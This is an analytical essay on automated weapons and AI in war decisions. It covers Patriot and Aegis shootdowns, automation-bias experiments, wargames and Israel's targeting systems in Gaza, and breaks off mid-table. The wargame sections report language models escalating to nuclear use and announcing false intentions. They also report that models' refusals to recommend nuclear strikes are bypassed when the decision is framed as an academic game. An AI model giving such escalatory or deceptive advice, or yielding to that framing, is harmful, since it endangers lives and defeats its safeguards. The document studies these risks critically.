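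The Patriot's two modes differ most at the moment of firing. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop and must approve firing. In automatic mode, the human is only on the loop, and the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the system. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years.

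Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where mistakes are more likely. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to direct. In Hawley's account, the Army was so pleased with the Patriot after the war that it relied on automatic mode from then on, while reducing its crews' training and experience.

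Aegis does a similar job on US warships. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that it automated target classification and weapon choice, and could automate the whole sequence from tracking to firing. Officers can also keep the decision to fire, as they did on the USS Vincennes.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats in Iranian waters when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack, challenged it several times by radio and got no answer. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board, as ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) recounts.

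Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer, at first described an aircraft behaving like an attacker, diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation. Fogarty found that the airliner was climbing through its proper corridor at no more than 475 miles an hour and transmitting a civilian identification code.

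Aegis had the correct altitude data throughout, but the crew reported that the aircraft was descending. The official investigations mainly blamed human error under stress, including "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit it. Ding puts more weight on the design of the display, which gave the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. An aircraft that rose from 8,400 to 9,000 feet in 20 seconds, for example, was climbing at 1,800 feet a minute. The arithmetic is simple, but the crew would have had to do it while the Vincennes was fighting gunboats. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, recalled "literally screaming at my boss" after pressing for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

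Another possible cause is a mix-up over track numbers, the labels Aegis gives to the objects it follows. The system may have given the airliner a new number, 4131, and reused its old one, 4474, for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have heard that it was descending. Or somebody may have misread the falling distance to the airliner as its altitude. These explanations are compatible with scenario fulfilment, since a crew expecting an attack had less reason to question a falling number.

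Supporters of automation can cite the Vincennes as a case where the crew made a mistake that the machine didn't. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Ding makes the narrower claim that the system supplied accurate data. On his account, we can't tell whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner, because that would have depended on the firing rule. Under a rule to engage any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored radio calls, the system might also have shot it down.

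The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Some of the pressure came from the ship's pursuit of the gunboats into Iranian waters. The crew had time to read the altitude several times, but nobody corrected the mistake.

### The Patriots in Iraq

In 2003 the errors came from the Patriot's computer, and its crews trusted its output. Late on 22 March, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen.

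The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory causes found by the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted codes that could have served as a backup. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the lack of this equipment might also have made it harder to get the codes.

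The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Firing quickly gained them nothing. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which would probably have saved two lives. But the crew could not have known that, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

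The ministry says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes the accident to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode may not have mattered much, since people who have learned to trust the screen will probably approve what it shows. In another incident about 12 hours earlier, a crew tried to intervene, but their battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired before they could override it, according to a battle log quoted in Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004).

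Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. The crew had left the system on automatic so they could take cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Commanders had already tried to put people back in control before a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would fire as soon as a launcher was ready.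 The interceptor flew towards the false track, found the F/A-18 with its own seeker and hit it, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what they were trained to do. He has an interest in saying so, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the British board also criticised the training, and SpaceNews reported in 2005 that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, thought the Patriot had too much autonomy.

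By the Army's count, Patriots intercepted all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles they engaged. Including the two friendly aircraft, two of 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The danger to any one flight was small, since coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, but the error rate per engagement matters more to a crew deciding whether to believe the screen.

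### Why crews do not catch the mistakes

After the war the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that armies should not expect operators to stay vigilant that way. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. They stop checking and lose track of the situation, so when something goes wrong they spend the first part of the minute available working out what is happening.

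Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The law had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, he writes, but people who built and used them thought that "a warm body" at the control station was enough. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved, but Hawley's evidence suggests that this would do little without long practice on hard cases. Although the Army began teaching crews to question the Patriot's classifications, by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

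Experiments have measured how readily people defer to a machine on a task like this one. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times, and then identified ten more that were partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each. After most answers, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

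Respondents with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with a middling background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Respondents had also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who score so close to chance have good reason to accept advice, so some of the changes were probably sensible.

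Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and background in AI. As a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%. This is encouraging, but the study can't show that military training was the cause, because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians.

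The study also reports that both groups often showed algorithm aversion, or rejection of a machine's good advice, at rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures may be misleading, because the study seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine versions of the test involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The study counts 516, which is close to that total.

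Neither experiment reproduces the Patriot crews' situation. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, too quickly to get bored, and they were not under fire. Their AI adviser was wrong about half the time, whereas people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5% against 4.6%) when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but the Army had told its Patriot crews to trust a system that was not reliable enough to justify it.

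### Crowded skies in the first days of a war

The Tornado's loss shows why the opening days are hazardous. Thousands of aircraft were flying, many of them through airspace that Patriots covered, and the planners who set the Tornado's route had not accounted for the batteries' positions. The Patriot battery was working without its full equipment. Its crew were expecting missiles and had trained to recognise threats in general rather than false alarms. Identification checks also missed a fault on the Tornado. Ground crews tested its encrypted IFF before it started its engines, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem, yet there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query on its mission. After the accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that a control authority query every aircraft after take-off and get a reply.

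Similar conditions existed over Kuwait in the first days of the US war with Iran. Three US F-15E fighters went down on the night of 1 March 2026, Washington time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which most readers would take to mean ground-launched missiles.

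Later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti pilot instead. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles at the American jets while responding to Iranian drones. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* noted that the damage to one aircraft was consistent with a missile hit from behind, but that neither government had confirmed who fired. No official finding on the cause appears to have been published since, and no public evidence shows that automation played a part. If the reports are right, this was a human mistake that a ban on automatic modes would not have prevented.

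The danger continues after the first days of a war. On 4 December 2026, more than nine months into the same war, the United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that another American aircraft had fired on it soon after Iranian drone and missile launches in the area. The pilot survived. In December 2024, more than a year into the US Navy's fight with the Houthis in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The opening days are probably worse, because crews are new to the conditions and equipment is missing, but these cases can't prove it. More aircraft also fly then, which creates more chances to make a mistake.

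### When to let the machine fire

How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a track is a real attack, *M* the number of people who die if it is real and the crew hold fire, and *F* the number who die if the crew fire at a friendly or civilian aircraft. Firing saves lives on average if

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a real anti-radiation missile would kill 10 soldiers and firing at a Tornado by mistake would kill two people, the crew should fire when the chance of a real attack is above 17%. If an attacking fighter would kill 50 sailors but the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the crew should be at least 85% sure it is a fighter before firing. A single threshold for both situations would be too cautious in the first or too reckless in the second. These calculations leave out the option of waiting, which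 is valuable when a few more seconds would show what the object is.

Crews often have no time to wait before firing at a ballistic missile, and little else flies like one. Not firing can also be deadly, as it was in 1991, when a software fault stopped a Patriot from intercepting a Scud that then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. It is unclear how many of the nine interceptions in 2003 a crew could have ordered by hand, but the number would fall quickly in a larger salvo.

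The case for automatic fire is therefore strong against ballistic missiles and weak against anything that could be an aircraft. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes an exception for supervised defences against sudden attack, which is reasonable for ballistic missiles. But a system may fire at a missile that does not exist, as the F/A-18 case shows. Requiring a separate sensor to confirm the track might have prevented that, just as comparing sensors exposed the false nuclear warnings. Confirmation would take seconds, however, and would sometimes let a real missile through.

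More time alone would not have been enough in the other cases. A proposed five-second minimum for human decisions would not have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute, or the crew of the Vincennes, who had four. They needed better information and practice in questioning what they saw, and their superiors could have provided both before the fighting began. People also control an automatic system largely in advance, when they choose its criteria, load its codes and decide which threats it may engage without human approval.

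After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets the Patriots were defending, so the restriction caused no deaths.

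## Wargames and simulations of crises on the edge of war

The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were already at war. A similar mistake between two countries at peace could start a war. AI is not known to have started one, so most of the evidence comes from games in which people or language models play governments and commanders. These games give good reason to be wary of handing authority to machines before a war starts, but they can't show how often doing so would end badly.

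### Two routes into a war

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways AI could enter a government's decision to use force. One is automated self-defence, in which a system responds on its own to an attack, as when an underwater drone returns fire or software retaliates for a cyber attack. In the other, a decision-support system predicts what an adversary will do or recommends a response, but leaders still decide. Erskine and Miller think AI advice on going to war is imminent, partly because governments already use AI to analyse intelligence.

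Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones, each programmed to fire back if attacked. One drone misreads a collision as an attack and fires, and the other side's drones fire back. Both governments soon have recordings of the other side shooting, though no minister decided to open fire. Ministers can still stop the fighting, but they must now do so after losses and in front of an angry public.

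*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) summarises several sources of such errors listed by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks. A system may be poorly trained, an enemy may corrupt its data, or two AI systems may interact in ways that neither side intended. Testing can reduce errors from poor training, but it is less effective against errors from interactions, because the enemy's drones are not available for testing. Deeks also warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

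Advice can lead to war even when leaders keep the formal decision. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a government that values a successful attack half as much as peace should strike once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 50%. If software wrongly raised the government's estimate from 40% to 60%, its leaders would choose an attack they would have rejected with the correct estimate.

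*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) gives reasons to distrust such estimates. Software can count tanks and money, but much of a war's outcome depends on morale, will and luck. American officials in Vietnam relied on statistics and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, a system might have correctly predicted a quick military victory for NATO but missed the country's collapse afterwards.

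People also make these mistakes without AI. Renic points out that Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. He worries that a precise-looking number will make leaders more confident and less likely to ask what they mean by success. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, whose work Erskine's report also summarises, are more hopeful and think AI could help leaders recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear. That seems possible, since software could prompt a leader to consider this explanation even if it couldn't reliably estimate how likely it is.

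### When people play the commanders

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research institute, in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players held authority at the start and chose how much of it to give to the machines. They put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation.

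Schwartz and Horowitz described the same motive for automating nuclear threats. The danger is that a player can no longer hold back if the threat fails. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A captain might notice that an enemy warship has slowed down and turned its guns away, but a system that looks only for armed ships within range would miss the gesture.

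The RAND game was exploratory, and one game can show that this sequence of events is possible but not that it is likely. The researchers also drew some tentative lessons, including that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, but that an ally might not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run crisis games for several years. According to the Hoover Institution, her International Crisis Wargame Series was an experiment to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability, and researchers have since used it for other new technologies. A player brief from the Hoover Institution (2023) describes a crisis over Taiwan in which China holds an exercise that appears to simulate an amphibious invasion, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier group from Japan towards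 the strait. The players face a version of the problem of 1914, because an invasion exercise and preparations for an invasion look much the same from outside.

AI has a more direct role in a simulated war between the United States and China that the journalist Joshua Keating took part in. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) thought that his team's choices could soon be real ones, since the Pentagon is developing large numbers of cheap AI-enabled drones to resist an invasion of Taiwan. 112.ua's *AI-Driven Simulation Reveals How a US-China War Over Taiwan Could Ignite* describes the scenario, in which an American arms package for Taiwan leads to large Chinese exercises. During the exercises, Chinese maritime militia fire on an American helicopter without killing anyone. Both governments rely on AI to guide their military decisions. People hold the formal authority, but their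 decision about the helicopter depends on how software interprets the shooting.

A larger set of games gave less reason for alarm. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying how much AI a rival great power had. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Players tended to combine several instruments of power, much as governments did before AI.

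This is compatible with RAND's result. CSIS tested whether a rival's AI changes people's decisions, while RAND's players had machines that acted after people had decided. Leaders could plan as before and still lose control of what followed.

### Language models as leaders

Games with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera, Schneider and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, lists them as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. Over 14 simulated days the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all of them escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

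*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, however, that nuclear attacks were rare and that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. It adds that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

Rivera and colleagues did not include human players, so their results cannot show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. They found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and that small changes to the scenario altered the models' responses.

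*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared more recent models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Qwen, with human participants. Both the people and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the people were in the middle of the range. Escalation during a game is therefore not enough to show that a model is unusually aggressive.

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be false.

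In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing.

Time pressure seems to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. If it explains even part of it, a model that gives restrained advice in a test without a deadline could give very different advice in the first hours of a war.

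The game sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, while Gemini chose the third deliberately. In one of the accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had ordered a nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets", and the game turned it into a full exchange.

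The models' forecasts also failed at the most critical moment. The models often predicted their opponents well in open-ended games. But in two games with deadlines, just before the turn that ended in nuclear war, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stop short of using nuclear weapons. In one of those games, the forecast would have misled a leader even though Gemini had also noted that earlier empty threats might be hiding a real attack.

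According to a New York Post headline, AI models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, accepts this description, though he thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers. But Payne's games had no human players, so the models can only be compared with real leaders since 1945, who had cities to lose and were not playing a game that somebody had to win.

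A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that has adapted a language model for American defence users. They gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

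The 2% and Payne's 95% differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include at least one use. A rate of 95% would require a chance of about 9% at each choice. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne let crises build up over many turns and made his players compete to win.

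For a leader seeking advice, inconsistency may be a worse problem than aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times and got the same answer every time on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once probably won't see that recommendation. Asking five times takes little time and gives a 67% chance of seeing it at least once, but someone then has to decide which answer to believe.

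The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Their study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

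*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) placed nine models in an invented conflict over a scarce resource and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard, because a planner can get around them by describing a real decision as an exercise.

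The aggression may not come from the models. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They report that the players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

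League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets. They can't be sure which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. Even if their explanation is right, it is not very reassuring, because governments at war also have goals, and an armed force that buys software to help it win will presumably give the software that goal.

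### Could there be a flash war?

In all of these games the players took turns, but automated systems could react to each other without waiting. The usual warning about this is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when a large sale of futures contracts set off a chain of reactions among trading programs. American share prices plunged within minutes, temporarily wiping out about $1 trillion. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that military systems could interact in the same way and produce a war through moves that were each sensible on their own. It adds that people made the crash worse by selling in panic, so human involvement would not necessarily stop such a spiral.

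Suppose each side answers every strike with *r* strikes of its own. If *r* is 0.8, the fighting dies out after a total of five strikes. If *r* is 1.2, there have been 26 strikes after ten rounds and the number is still growing. This could happen even if both sides intended to retaliate in exact proportion, with *r* at 1, but overestimated the damage they had suffered by 20%.

How fast this happens depends on distance. If the two sides' drones are so close that each round takes 20 seconds, ten rounds will be over in a little more than three minutes, before any minister has heard about the first. If the drones have to fly 60 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour, each round takes 20 minutes and ten rounds take more than three hours, which leaders could use to telephone each other. Trading programs don't face this delay. They can also pass the same contracts back and forth thousands of times,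 while each missile can be used only once.

A flash war is therefore most plausible where forces are already close together, as in the disputed strait, or where an attack has no distance to travel, as in cyberspace. It is less plausible for a large land war. The center imagines commanders with only minutes to respond to Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan or Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the land between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. That is about right for the paratroopers, since an aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour crosses the narrowest part of the Taiwan Strait in about 16 minutes, but the tanks would need well over an hour to cross the gap. A fast skirmish could still give leaders a reason to start a war that unfolds more slowly.

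The analogy with stock markets is weakest on how to stop an escalation. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and regulators added them for individual shares after 2010. They work because the exchange controls the market and every trader has to obey. The center acknowledges that no one has that authority on a battlefield. It proposes a treaty under which all AI systems would pause their attacks, but continue to collect intelligence, if a measure of escalation rose too quickly.

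An aggressor could try to achieve its aims without triggering the pause, as the center also acknowledges. A more basic difficulty is that a government losing ground would have to leave this software running on its own weapons and trust that the enemy had done the same. Traders accept a halt because they can see that everyone else has stopped, and share prices can recover the same afternoon, but a country that pauses while its enemy keeps firing may not get back what it loses.

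### A blockade that nobody can call off

Automatic responses might also prevent wars. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) describes a scenario from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. He imagines that the US Navy ships blockading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis were autonomous and would fire on any Soviet ship that broke the blockade. If the Soviet leaders knew this in advance, they could not hope that an American captain or president would lose his nerve, so avoiding a war would be entirely up to them.

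It all depends on whether they believe it. Suppose the Soviet leaders will turn their ships back only if they think the chance of being fired on is above 50%, and they think human captains would fire 30% of the time. If they see a 50% chance that the automatic system is real, they expect to be fired on with a probability of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%

and they turn back. If they see only a 20% chance that it is real, the figure falls to 44% and they sail on. An automatic blockade then fires for certain. If they had sailed towards human captains instead, there would have been a 70% chance, by their own estimate, that nobody fired. The automatic system deters better when the enemy believes in it and is more dangerous when the enemy does not.

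It would be hard to convince the enemy that the ships were automatic. A Soviet officer could see an American destroyer but not whether its software needed an order to act. Washington would have a strong incentive to announce that the ships were automatic and secretly keep a way to override them, and Moscow would know that. Publishing the software might help, but it would also show the Soviet navy how to deceive the ships. The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, but their respondents read a written scenario and did not have to judge whether a real system existed.

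The system could also fire by mistake. A freighter might cross the line because its steering had failed, or because Moscow's order to turn back had arrived late. A human captain could wait to find out why, and a president might let a ship through to keep negotiations going. An automatic blockade deters because it removes these options. That might be a reasonable trade in a dispute over fishing boats, but between nuclear powers it risks an enormous loss for an advantage that disappears if the enemy suspects a bluff.

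### What games can show about real leaders

Schneider told the Hoover Institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. By that definition, Payne's contests are not wargames. An essay in War on the Rocks likewise describes the data from wargames as fundamentally human, because players bring their own knowledge, beliefs and tolerance for risk. League and Dawson disagree with limiting wargames to human players. They expect teams of people and AI to make future decisions, so they want to study both.

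Human players are a better guide than language models to how leaders would act, but not a perfect one. They know that nobody will die, and they have usually come to do something, which League and Dawson think biases games towards action. A president can wait a day for a reply, but players who have come for an afternoon probably won't. This would make games overstate the danger of escalation. On the other hand, players don't have the fear, exhaustion and angry colleagues that could make a real leader act rashly.

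Games with people are also too few to measure rare events. If delegation to machines led to an unwanted war in 5% of crises, a set of ten games would include no such war about 60% of the time. Language models can play thousands of games, but that removes only random variation. A model trained on books that treat nuclear weapons as usable will make the same error in every game. League and Dawson found that in their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was repeating history.

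Games are more reliable for comparisons where only one thing changes. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list. This would help settle what causes the escalation, but it would not show what a leader does with a model's advice, which Jensen and colleagues leave to future research. A useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis and the same AI recommendation, with ten minutes to decide in some games and a day in others.

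## Israel's strikes on Gaza after 7 October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Hamas gunmen still inside Israel, the Israeli army's command gave up some of its control to strike faster, as RAND's players had done in a game. It let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on thousands of places in Gaza, even if an attack might endanger up to 20 civilians. Within days the army was also relying heavily on software to find new targets. Because the army handed more authority to officers and to software in the same week, it is hard to tell how much harm each change did.

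### The order of 7 October

The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024. Its reporters had reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, over 25 of whom had helped approve strikes, according to Ynetnews. Before the war, senior command typically kept the authority to approve such strikes. Officers approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They sometimes accepted up to five civilian casualties, but rarely ten or more. The new order lowered the rank needed to approve a strike, raised the number of civilians an officer could put at risk, and allowed attacks on low-ranking Hamas members who had not been priority targets.

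A second order, issued at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, limited the number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day. Army sources told the Times that this was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. The cap was still a constraint, because the army attacked 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day. At that pace, it would have held the average to about one endangered civilian per target. Officers who used the full allowance of 20 civilians per strike would have reached the cap after 25 strikes. The command removed the cap two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful.

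The army tightened its rules from November 2023. It halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in low-priority strikes and dropped fewer bombs to save munitions.

Senior officers still decided on the most important targets, but they were no more restrained, and in some attacks on Hamas leaders they knowingly endangered more than 100 civilians. Keeping decisions at a high level protects civilians only if the people making them want to. Like the Pentagon's 2015 change, the order both raised the limit and let lower-ranking officers decide, so we can't tell from it what mid-ranking officers would have done under the old limit.

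### From data to a target

The army's two best-known targeting systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, are both decision-support systems. Gospel suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets, while Lavender deals with people.

Gospel combines satellite images, intercepted calls and other data to point an analyst to objects that may be linked to an armed group. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says the analyst should then examine the basis for the suggestion and decide whether the object is a military target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. Other specialists should then add their assessments before an operational commander decides whether to strike.

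Lavender starts from examples of known militants. According to the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal scholar Emelie Andersin, the system reportedly searches the rest of the population for similar patterns, such as whom people communicate with, which nicknames they use and whether their phone once belonged to a militant. It gives each person a score from 1 to 100. The army then chose a threshold and treated everyone above it as a militant, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from +972 Magazine, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet that first reported on Lavender. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person had gone home, and the air force could then bomb the house.

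The officers who spoke to +972 and the army disagree about nearly every step after the first suggestion.

| Step | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a person | Lavender's score decides who counts as a militant | Lavender organises existing intelligence and is not a list of people to attack |
| Checking identity | An officer confirms that the person is male | An analyst examines the intelligence and an intelligence officer approves the finding |
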